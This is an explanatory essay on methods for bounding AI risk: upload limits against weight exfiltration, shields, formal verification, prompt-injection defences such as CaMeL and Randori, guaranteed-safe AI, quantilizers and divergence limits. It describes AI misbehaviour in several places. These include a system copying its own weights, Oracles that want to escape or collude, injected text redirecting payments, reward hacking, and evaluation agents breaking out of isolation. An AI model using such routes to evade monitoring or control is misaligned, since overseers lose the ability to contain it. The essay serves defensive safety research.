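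The study's method avoids much of the difficulty of predicting what an AI system can do. An analyst can assume that the system is extremely capable and ask what the weapons themselves could achieve. Researchers can measure the energy in the world's nuclear arsenals, how diseases spread and the warming effect of a gas. The study's approach is similar to that of LA-602, a report on what any bomb could do to the air.

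The RAND team thought even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors, because people are numerous and widely scattered, and some grow their own food. They considered extinction through pathogens extremely difficult but could not rule it out, because a capable attacker might release several diseases and then pursue the survivors. They could not rule out the climate scenario either, because some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the planet uninhabitable.

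In each case, an AI system would need to intend extinction, control important physical systems, get people to help or keep them from noticing, and keep operating without people to maintain it. The RAND team thought this would be immensely difficult and would probably take a long time, giving people chances to respond. But they found no law of nature that prevented it, and they did not estimate its probability.

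Finding all three scenarios impossible would not have ruled out extinction, because a highly capable system might use a method outside the list.

Extinction is also a much higher threshold than catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, so a proof that some people would always survive would not rule out such a disease.

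## Restricting a system's actions and proving that the restriction holds

Natural limits leave AI systems much room, but engineers can impose narrower ones. A system's *action space* is the set of outputs or operations available to it, such as the messages it can send, the commands it can run and the machines it can control. The people who connect a system to the world choose that set. If no sequence of permitted actions can cause a catastrophe, the system's knowledge and goals don't matter. This kind of argument requires a complete account of how the system can affect the world and good grounds for believing that the restriction will hold, but no measurement of the system's abilities or theory of how training shapes its goals.

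### Counting the bytes that leave

A model's parameters, also called its weights, are stored in a very large file. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and a system trying to run itself outside its developer's control would have to copy it too. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the only link to the outside carries at most 1 megabyte per second. Copying them takes at least

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 2 × 10⁶ seconds

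or about 23 days, however intelligent the thief. Ryan Greenblatt proposed such a limit in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He suggested that it might hold even if attackers completely controlled the servers that run the model, because a cap on total uploads is fairly simple to enforce. Rinberg, who has worked on related defences, reports that Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this purpose.

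This argument has a real safety margin. If a company needs at most three days to notice a theft and cut the link, the thief needs almost eight times as long as the company allows. Both figures are in days, and a reader can see what would change them. The margin depends on several premises:

- There is no second channel. A forgotten gigabit connection could carry the same file in under four and a half hours, and a portable drive that holds 2 terabytes fits in a pocket.
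- The thief cannot make the file much smaller. Developers can often store each parameter in a quarter of its original space with little loss of performance, which would cut the 23 days to less than six.
- Somebody notices in time. A thief who uses only a tenth of the link's capacity attracts less attention and still finishes in about 231 days, unless the company also caps the total or replaces the model first.
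- The weights are what the thief needs. Someone who collects enough of the model's answers may be able to train an imitation through distillation without copying the file.

A review posted under the LessWrong version of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) praises upload limits for slowing theft so much that thieves would need a physical attack. This is a gain, because breaking into a building is harder and riskier than breaking into a server from abroad. But a physical attack is another channel for theft, so the argument that the restriction holds must also cover guards and locks.

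The limit also applies to text sent to paying customers, so a company has to raise it as a model becomes more popular, which shrinks the margin. A token of English text takes about 4 bytes, so 1 megabyte per second carries about 250,000 tokens a second, enough for 5,000 copies of a model writing 50 tokens a second each. The training cluster in the earlier example could generate 3.5 million tokens a second, or 14 megabytes a second. At that rate, 2 terabytes would get out in about 40 hours. If the company compressed the text eightfold before sending it, which is feasible for ordinary English, it could lower the limit enough that the theft would take about 13 days.

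Even if all the premises hold, the limit bounds only the theft of a large file. The Slammer worm, which spread to most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes in 2003, fitted into a 404-byte packet that would cross the same link in less than half a millisecond. Some proposals reduce the output to a few bits per question, but a useful system usually has to send more than that, so developers need restrictions based on what an output does.

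### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it will try some bad actions before it learns to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) puts a second program, the *shield*, between the learner and its surroundings. The designers write a *specification*, which is a formal statement of the allowed outcomes or behaviours, and a simplified model of how the surroundings respond to actions. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the surroundings and finds every state from which a controller can stay safe whatever the surroundings do. The shield blocks any action that might lead out of this set of states.

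Suppose a learner controls the valve on a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. While the valve is open, the water can rise by up to 2 litres a second, and once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. If the learner opened it at 95 litres, the tank wouldn't overflow in the first second, but the level could reach 101 litres before the valve could close. The shield therefore blocks the learner from opening the valve above 94 litres. The tank won't overflow during or after training, whether the learner is clever, incompetent or malicious.

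The guarantee assumes that the pipe delivers at most 2 litres a second. If the real pipe can deliver 3, the shield will open the valve at 94 litres and the level may reach 103, even though the proof is still correct for the tank in the model. Designers can guard against this by assuming the highest possible flow, which the water company can tell them.

A model can also have too many states for a computer to check one by one. A tank with 100 possible levels is easy to analyse, but ten connected tanks have 10²⁰ combinations of levels. Researchers can group states together, but each grouping simplifies the model further. A shield for an assistant with internet access would need a model of everything the assistant might affect.

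### Verified software

Programs are easier to model than the world, because engineers write them in languages with exact rules. *Formal verification* means proving that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, which is a *microkernel*. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory each program can use and how programs communicate. The developers of seL4 completed the main proof in 2009. An engineer who trusts the proof can run an unreliable program beside a critical one and rely on the kernel to keep them apart.

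*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the British government funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), estimates that that proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly a line and a half per person per working day. The result has resisted attack well. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, teams used verified software to protect vehicle control systems, including those of a manned helicopter. Specialists then tried to break into these systems and could not defeat the protections.

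Ord and colleagues divide a safety argument into theory, model and calculation. Verification makes a mistake in the calculation very unlikely, because a computer checks every step of the proof, but the chance that the model is wrong stays about the same. The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor, worked correctly. In 2014, researchers showed that a program that reads memory very rapidly could change bits in nearby memory it had no permission to access. A model that assumes memory cells never disturb each other cannot include this attack.

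ARIA hopes to extend proofs down through the compiled program to the hardware. It says its cybersecurity work does not cover attacks that trick employees, exploit misconfigured systems, tamper with suppliers or use physical side channels, which leak information through effects such as power consumption. The agency estimates that attacks without elements such as phishing, tampering with suppliers and other social engineering account for 30 to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. By that estimate, even perfectly verified software would not prevent most of the cost.

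Most isolation in use today has not been proven to hold. In July 2026, supposedly isolated AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A safety argument that assumed these agents were isolated would have failed.

### Agents that read untrusted data

AI agents are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, a problem that ordinary programs mostly avoid. A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so it can treat a sentence in an email or web page as an order. Training a model or a filter to recognise malicious text helps, but attackers can keep rewording the text until it gets through.

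CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits what such text can do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension that aims to check an agent's plan before it runs, describes how the original works. One model, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second, quarantined model reads emails and files but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and tags each value with its source.

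Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The planner writes a program that finds the email, uses the quarantined model to extract the account number and amount, and makes the payment. A malicious sentence in the email cannot add a step that forwards the user's files, because the planner never sees the email. But the sentence can make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. The tag shows that this number came from an untrusted source, so a policy can block the payment or require the user to confirm it.

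In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. They tried nine attacks on each task, three times each. They also tested their own agent, Randori. Some CaMeL runs did not finish, and the table leaves those out of the attack figures.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
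|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks without policy checks. In about two thirds of the combinations, the attack needed a tool that the planner's program would normally have no reason to use. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks, but with them the agent completed only a little over half as many tasks.

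*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and says it should shrink as models get better at planning. The banking results are less encouraging, though they cover only one kind of work. A better planner can avoid mistakes, but it cannot complete a task that the policy forbids. For example, a rule against acting on untrusted files blocks any request to read such a file and act on it. Garby and colleagues point to a similar drop in another system, which completed 15 of 21 workplace messaging tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

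The absence of successful attacks is also limited evidence that the restriction holds. The more difficult attacks involved only 47 combinations of task and attack. Garby and colleagues calculate that attackers could fail on all 47 and still have a true success rate of up to 7.6%. A stronger claim requires a proof that the restriction works.

### Proving that the tags work

CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. Security researchers have known about one of these since the 1970s. CaMeL tags a variable as secret when an instruction that depends on a secret changes it. But if the secret causes the program to skip the instruction, the variable keeps its public tag, and anyone who sees that it did not change can infer the secret. Another gap is that the loop that restarts the program after a failure is outside the tracked program. Whether the policy blocked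 an attempt reveals one bit, so repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already warned that the planner's programs use a form of Python, which has features that make strong guarantees difficult. It recommended a simpler language designed for security. Garby and colleagues built one, called LLMbda, in which every value has a tag and every operation passes it on. They proved a *noninterference* theorem about it in Lean. The theorem means that changing a secret value cannot change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, except through whether the program finishes. It also means that changing untrusted data cannot change what the program does with trusted values.

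The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. It treats the model as a source of random text and assumes nothing about its abilities or intentions, so the guarantee would also hold for a much more capable model. Testing could not provide this kind of bound. The guarantee still requires the people who write the tools to tag each source correctly and to put a check on every sensitive operation. The proof also assumes that all tools and data are inside the program, but real agents use outside services.

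Part of Randori's advantage over CaMeL with policy checks on comes from an override that lets the planner *endorse* an untrusted value, which means declaring in advance that the program may treat it as trusted. Both successful attacks on Randori used this override. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without the override, Randori blocked this attack but completed fewer tasks. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 26 of 48 instead of 31, still more than CaMeL's 18.

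No rule about where data comes from can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file. The agent did what the user asked, and the harm came through an action the user had permitted. Similarly, restricting an agent's actions doesn't restrict what people do with its answers. An agent that summarises hotel reviews may only be able to reply, but a dishonest review can still influence where its user stays. If a persuasive system advises ministers or engineers, what they do on its advice could matter far more than anything it does with its tools.

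### World model, specification and verifier

Proofs about code cannot close that gap, because the harm depends on what happens after the output leaves the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending the proof to the outside world using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world behaves as the model predicts. Above some level of risk, the developer would have to supply this evidence before using the system.

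The verifier's evidence often takes the form of a *certificate*, an object that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller is cooling a vat of chemicals that would explode if it became 30 degrees hotter. Each minute the temperature rises by one degree with probability 1/3 and falls by one degree with probability 2/3, and the process ends once the vat is cold. Let d be the number of degrees left before an explosion, and define

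V = 2⁻ᵈ

One degree of warming doubles V and one degree of cooling halves it, so the expected value of V after a minute is ⅓ × 2V + ⅔ × ½V, which equals V. When the vat explodes, d is 0 and V is 1. If a quantity is never negative and does not rise on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. V starts at 2⁻³⁰, so the chance that the vat ever explodes is at most 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion.

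Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion trials without an explosion. The certificate takes a few lines of arithmetic, which anyone can check without knowing how the controller works or how the formula was found. Researchers use the same type of function for systems with neural-network controllers, where a computer has to search for V.

However, the bound is very sensitive to the world model. If the probability of warming is 0.4 instead of 1/3, the bound becomes (2/3)³⁰, or about five in a million, which is more than 5,000 times weaker. An engineer can measure that probability for a vat, but almost nobody could measure the corresponding quantities for a financial panic.

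### When nobody knows which model is right

One response is to consider many possible world models at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) derives an upper limit on the probability of harm when the true model is unknown. A guardrail would calculate this limit before each action and block the action if the limit was too high.

The guardrail starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world works and gives each one a prior probability. As data arrive, it updates these to posterior probabilities. Let h* be the true hypothesis and P(h*) its prior. If the data really do come from h*, its posterior is unlikely to fall very far, and the probability that it ever falls below δ × P(h*) is at most δ. The reason is the same as for the vat, since 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis does not rise on average. So with probability at least 1 − δ,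 the true hypothesis always remains among those with a posterior of at least δ × P(h*). The probability of harm from an action is then no greater than

the maximum of P(harm | action, h) over all h with P(h | data) ≥ δ × P(h*)

Suppose the true hypothesis had a prior of at least 10%, and δ is 1%. The guardrail must then check every hypothesis with a posterior of at least 0.1%. Suppose three hypotheses qualify. The first has a posterior of 96% and predicts a one in a million chance of harm. The second has a posterior of 3.8% and predicts a one in 10,000 chance. The third has a posterior of only 0.2% but predicts a 20% chance. The average of these predictions, weighted by posterior, is about 0.04%, while the bound is the highest of them, 20%. A guardrail that uses the bound would block the action, as it should if the third hypothesis is true.

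This caution becomes very restrictive when the stakes are high. The limit can fail with probability δ, and a 1% chance of failure is far too high when the result could be a catastrophe. But if δ is one in a billion, any hypothesis with a posterior probability of at least one in ten billion can block an action. A large set of hypotheses will nearly always include one that is this probable and predicts disaster, so the guardrail might permit almost nothing.

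The derivation also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and that someone can say how small its prior might be. Kelvin had no hypothesis that included radioactive heating. If he had used this method on hypotheses about a cooling Earth, more measurements would have raised the posterior of the best wrong hypothesis, and its predictions would not have given a reliable limit. A longer list makes this failure less likely but takes more computing power to search. If the search misses the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis, the limit will be too low. Bengio and colleagues present practical guardrails as an open problem.

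### Harms that resist specification

Someone must also define harm, which is fairly easy for some machines. The frequency of Britain's electricity grid should normally stay between 49.5 and 50.5 cycles per second, and a specification can include that range directly. Nobody has a comparable formula for determining whether a voter has been deceived or a government weakened. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme on mathematical guarantees, treats part of this as a social problem, because specifications involve choices about acceptable risk and the people affected may disagree.

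Andrew Dickson made a broader objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe the world correctly. Dickson argued that the threats people fear most from AI involve living things and societies, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail for a strong guarantee. Even a proof about a simple machine loses its value if its parts wear out or someone tampers with them, so people have to keep inspecting it.

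Defenders of the approach reply that a model can be useful without being exact. It can *over-approximate* the world by allowing for everything the real system might do, plus some things it cannot do. A proof that holds for all of these also holds for the real system. The 1946 calculation about igniting the atmosphere used the same approach, treating every collision between nitrogen nuclei as if it produced a reaction. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page of funded projects lists over-approximation as an aim of its theoretical work. Ammann also proposes checking during use whether observations still fit the model, with a backup controller that can take over.

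This reply is strong in engineering. A pipe has a maximum flow and a motor a maximum speed, so designers can allow for every possible value and still prove something useful. The reply is much weaker for people. A model that included everything a person might do after reading a paragraph would include disasters, so no paragraph could be proved safe. A narrower model would rely on psychology, which has no laws exact enough to rule out the behaviour it leaves out. Dickson's objection therefore allows proofs about power stations and firewalls, but it is hard to answer for a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

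### Cheaper proofs, and specifications that still need people

AI has sharply reduced the work of finding proofs, which is one of the obstacles. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, on which existing language models tried to write both a program and a proof that it was correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Verus (which is based on Rust) and 27% in Lean. Systems in late 2026 can do far more, as OpenAI showed when it formalised its result on matrix multiplication in Lean. A small group with a great deal of computing may soon be able to produce a proof that once took a team many years.

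People don't have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a small program called a *proof checker* tests each step against fixed rules. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple points out that this makes cheating harder than on ordinary programming tests. A model can write code that passes the chosen test cases and fails on others, but a proof has to cover every case. The checker itself could contain mistakes, and ARIA expects AI systems that search for proofs to find them, so it wants teams to verify the checkers too.

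A proof gives no protection if the specification is wrong. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of names, but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI system could easily prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. Most programmers would notice that omission, but far fewer would notice a missing condition in a power grid specification thousands of pages long. A system that searches hard for the easiest proof is likely to find programs that exploit such omissions.

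Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them as proofs become easier to produce. The programme is developing tools to help people examine both, for example by showing them unusual cases that a specification permits. AI can draft specifications and suggest missing conditions, but only people can say whether a draft captures what they want. If AI makes proofs a thousand times easier to produce but specifications still take as much human attention, writing and checking specifications will limit how much anyone can safely verify.

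### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director, is the largest attempt covered here to put these ideas into practice. It originally aimed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in fields such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. Showing this was meant to help build agreement that such AI should be deployed only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks the AI's proposed actions against a world model and a specification.

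The programme has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025, it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper, because Dalrymple expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary skills. It later abandoned a second round of funding for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the original strategy relied on the idea that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which rapid progress had proved wrong. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, says timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has also become less likely.

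The programme now has £59 million and is split into two parts. The first is building open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs together. The second applies proofs to cybersecurity, where the need is urgent and the systems are easier to specify. In its call for proposals, ARIA noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

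These projects have a more modest goal than the original programme. They aim to prove that particular pieces of software resist particular attacks, which would remove some of the ways an AI system could do damage. They don't try to prove that a general-purpose AI system is safe. Under ARIA's plan, teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component and one week for an independent group to attack it. The attackers may look for flaws in the specification, the threat model and the assumptions about hardware as well as in the code. The programme ends in late 2027, and the attacks should give the first substantial evidence of how well AI-written proofs protect software in practice.

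## Limiting how far a system departs from behaviour known to be safe

A proof about an AI system's effects needs a specification of harm, and nobody can write one for an assistant that talks to millions of people. Another kind of bounding argument avoids this requirement by starting from a *base distribution*, a reference pattern of behaviour that people assume has a known, low risk, such as what human employees do when given the same task. If every possible action is at most a thousand times as likely under the new system as under the base distribution, then a catastrophe is also at most a thousand times as likely, whatever form the catastrophe takes.

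### Choosing at random from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, turned this idea into a design called the *quantilizer*, introduced in the institute's *New paper* (2015). Theorists often model an AI agent as a *maximizer*, which picks the action with the highest expected score. A maximizer told to make money on the stock market might choose a plan that crashes the market, because its score counts only profit. A quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the best fraction q. If q is 0.01 and the base distribution consists of plans that human traders would write, it picks from the 1% of those plans with the highest expected profit.

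The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the best fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to 1. It gives all other actions a probability of zero. (An action on the boundary may get something in between.) So for every action,

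Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let C(a) be the probability that action a leads to a catastrophe. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × C(a)

The quantilizer's risk is at most 1/q times the base risk. If the base risk is 10⁻⁹ and q is 10⁻³, the quantilizer's risk is at most 10⁻⁶.

This result can be used without knowing C(a), because the bound covers the worst case, in which every dangerous action scores high enough to fall within the best fraction. Taylor also proved that no other method can get a higher expected score while giving the same guarantee against every possible harm.

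However, the proof requires that C(a) is never negative. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers scores that can overlook benefits as well as harms. If the overlooked benefits have no upper limit, they can cancel terrible harms in the base distribution's average, so a good average no longer shows that the harms are rare. This problem doesn't affect the bound above, because a probability of catastrophe can't be negative.

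### How the guarantee decays

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. If a company runs the quantilizer on a million separate tasks, each with a risk of 10⁻⁶, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000

or about 63%. The base distribution would have a risk of about 0.1% over the same million tasks.

The guarantee weakens much faster if the quantilizer chooses each step of a task separately. Suppose a catastrophe requires three unusual steps in a row, and people take each of them one time in a thousand. The base risk is then 10⁻⁹. A quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ at every step could take all three with certainty, so the bound on its risk is 1. Over T steps, the bound is (1/q)^T times the base risk. Even if the quantilizer discards only the worse half of its options at each step, the bound after 30 steps is about a billion times the base risk.

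A designer can avoid this by having the quantilizer choose among complete plans, so that q applies once to the whole task. But an agent that works for months would then need one very long plan, and someone would have to know the base risk of behaviour over the whole period. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

### Selecting with a limited number of bits

Developers can get much the same guarantee with *best-of-n*, which draws n answers from a base model and keeps the one with the highest score. A catastrophic answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most n times the base risk. With a base risk of 10⁻⁹ and 1,000 samples, the risk is again at most 10⁻⁶.

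This bound covers rare disasters, but best-of-n can still choose bad answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that if the scores are accurate only for typical answers, the method is open to *reward hacking*, in which an answer scores highly without being what people wanted. The paper proposes lowering the scores of unusual answers.

Choosing one of 2ᵏ options takes k bits of information, so k bits of selection can raise the probability of a rare outcome by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. We can use this bound to analyse a design from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) for an *Oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and it proposes letting the Oracle choose only from a short list of answers. For example, the Oracle might be asked to pick, from a list of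 companies, the one whose shares will do best next week.

Suppose an answer picked at random from a list of 2ᵏ would lead to catastrophe with probability p. Since p is the average risk over the list, the most dangerous answer has a risk of at most 2ᵏ × p. Choosing a particular answer takes k bits, so five bits can raise the risk at most 32-fold, ten bits 1,024-fold, and thirty bits just over a billion-fold. If the base risk is 10⁻⁹, the bound gives no protection at thirty bits. A language model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens selects 17 bits with each token, so two tokens exceed that limit.

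Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider splitting a question with 1,024 possible answers between two Oracles that give five bits each. Each half might be harmless alone, but the Oracles could choose halves that are dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking the first answer, giving the first Oracle its reward and shutting it down before asking the second. A single Oracle must also maximise only its reward for the current answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over several individually harmless answers.

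### A limit on the average

Developers of language models have mostly used a weaker kind of limit. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a language model's answers, and a separate *reward model* learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to give answers with high predicted scores. If this training goes too far, the language model exploits errors in the predictions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists symptoms such as repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that readers can follow but that ends in extremely wrong answers.

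To prevent this, developers commonly penalise the model for moving away from the base model it started as. They measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / B(x))

where P(x) is the new model's probability of producing output x and B(x) is the base model's. The unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. A quantilizer limits the ratio P(x)/B(x) for every output, whereas a KL limit applies only to the average of its logarithm. A very large ratio for one output is therefore possible if the others stay close to 1.

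To see how much risk this allows, divide all outputs into those that cause a catastrophe and those that don't. Let p be the base model's risk, r the new model's risk and D the limit on KL divergence. Grouping outputs can't increase the divergence, so

r × ln(r/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

The expression r × ln r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r) is never below −ln 2, and the term with ln(1 − p) can only add to the left side. This leaves

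r ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

With a base risk of 10⁻⁹ and a limit of 10 nats, r can be at most 10.69/20.72, or about 52%. A model can nearly reach this bound by producing the catastrophic output half the time, which contributes about 20 nats each time, and otherwise behaving like the base model, which contributes almost nothing. If the 10-nat limit applied to the log ratio of every output rather than their average, no output could become more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely, and the risk would stay below 2.3 × 10⁻⁵.

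A safer base model helps little under a KL limit. Cutting the base risk by another factor of a billion, to 10⁻¹⁸, only lowers the possible risk from about a half to about a quarter. To guarantee a risk of at most 10⁻⁶ from a base risk of 10⁻⁹, developers would have to set the limit at about six millionths of a nat, which allows almost no change from the base model.

The KL divergence of a finished model is therefore poor evidence of its safety unless people also know how it was made. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of at most about 5.9 nats and keeps the risk below 10⁻⁶, but another training method could raise the risk to almost a third with the same divergence.

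### When the score itself is wrong

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit may not even keep a model useful. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They treated the score as an answer's true value plus an error, and asked what happens if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are rare but not extremely rare.

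For example, suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t². An error above one million then has a probability of 10⁻¹². If training raises that probability to 1 in 100,000, the average score rises by at least 10 points. The KL divergence is only about 10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁷), or 0.00016 nats. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so the true quality has hardly changed. With still larger errors, the average score can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

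Kwa and colleagues also proved that relaxing the KL penalty can produce arbitrarily large gains in true value if true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. The two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed. In one test, a search found a strange text that raised the score by about 2 points, but producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. However, they doubted that errors are independent in practice and warned that future reward models might have heavier tails.

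A stricter measure of distance, such as *Rényi divergence*, reduces both problems. Rényi divergence has an adjustable order, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios. It becomes KL divergence as the order approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as the order goes to infinity. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the expected score finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed errors. In the paper's experiments, higher orders also kept the score closer to true quality than KL did, including when the researchers attacked the reward model with misleading tokens.

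For rare catastrophes, if the divergence of order 2 is at most D, then r is at most √(p × e^D). The table compares the highest possible risk under the three kinds of limit when the base risk is 10⁻⁹.

| Limit | On the logarithm of every ratio | On Rényi divergence of order 2 | On KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.08 |
| 5 nats | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.27 |
| 10 nats | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 0.52 |
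| 20 nats | 0.49 | 0.70 | nearly 1 |

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues trained a model to reason without any KL penalty, and Yu and colleagues argued that a model can be allowed to move far from its starting point if this improves its reasoning. The 2026 paper describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a faulty score but does not correct the score. A safety case for a model trained without any such limit cannot rely on a bound established for the base model.

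### Whose risk is known?

All these bounds depend on the base risk, so someone has to know it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe. It then asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose the acceptable level of risk. Testing cannot establish a base risk of 10⁻⁹ without billions of trials. Human behaviour has a longer record, but that record includes fraud, sabotage and murder. If one person in 100,000 would misuse a certain kind of laboratory access, a quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ could misuse it 1% of the time.

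*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses records of a safe system's behaviour to decide how far a new system may depart from it. As in importance sampling, the method weights each recorded action by the ratio of how often the new system would take it to how often the safe one does. If the new system would take an action five times as often, a violation by that action counts five times. The method starts with a tight limit on this ratio and loosens it for as long as the weighted rate of violations, plus an allowance for the limited data, stays within the user's tolerance. When the new system is in use, a filter rejects some of its proposed actions to keep the ratio within the limit.

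This gives a proven limit on the expected rate of violations, and users don't have to guess how much divergence is acceptable. It assumes that the world responds to actions as it did when the safe system was running. It also works best for violations common enough to appear in the safe system's records, such as false medical claims, and those records contain no catastrophes.

In its announcement, MIRI also noted that a limited agent might reach its goal by building a maximizer, and suggested that a quantilizer could avoid this if such delegation were very unusual in the base distribution. That was plausible in 2015, but engineers now hand work to AI agents every day. A base distribution drawn from their behaviour would therefore include delegation, and its base risk would have to include the risk from whatever those agents do.

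### Imitations that do what the original never would

A developer can only sample from a model that imitates people, not from the people themselves. Even if the people are safe, the model may take rare harmful actions more often than they do. Training does little to prevent this, because it barely penalises a model for giving a small probability to things people never do. Moving one millionth of the probability to a harmful action raises the average prediction error by about one millionth of a nat, which no developer would notice. A quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ could then take that action one time in a thousand.

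Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved that under a KL limit the problem persists however much data the imitator has. They considered an idealised imitator that considers every possible program for human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data, there is a longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. If the addition takes 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the original's weight, and more data can't reduce that fraction until the event occurs. Once it occurs, a system can switch to pursuing reward while adding no more than 20 bits, or about 14 nats, to its total KL divergence from the imitator.

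More data rules out some of these programs by making events familiar. But simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, and Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly.

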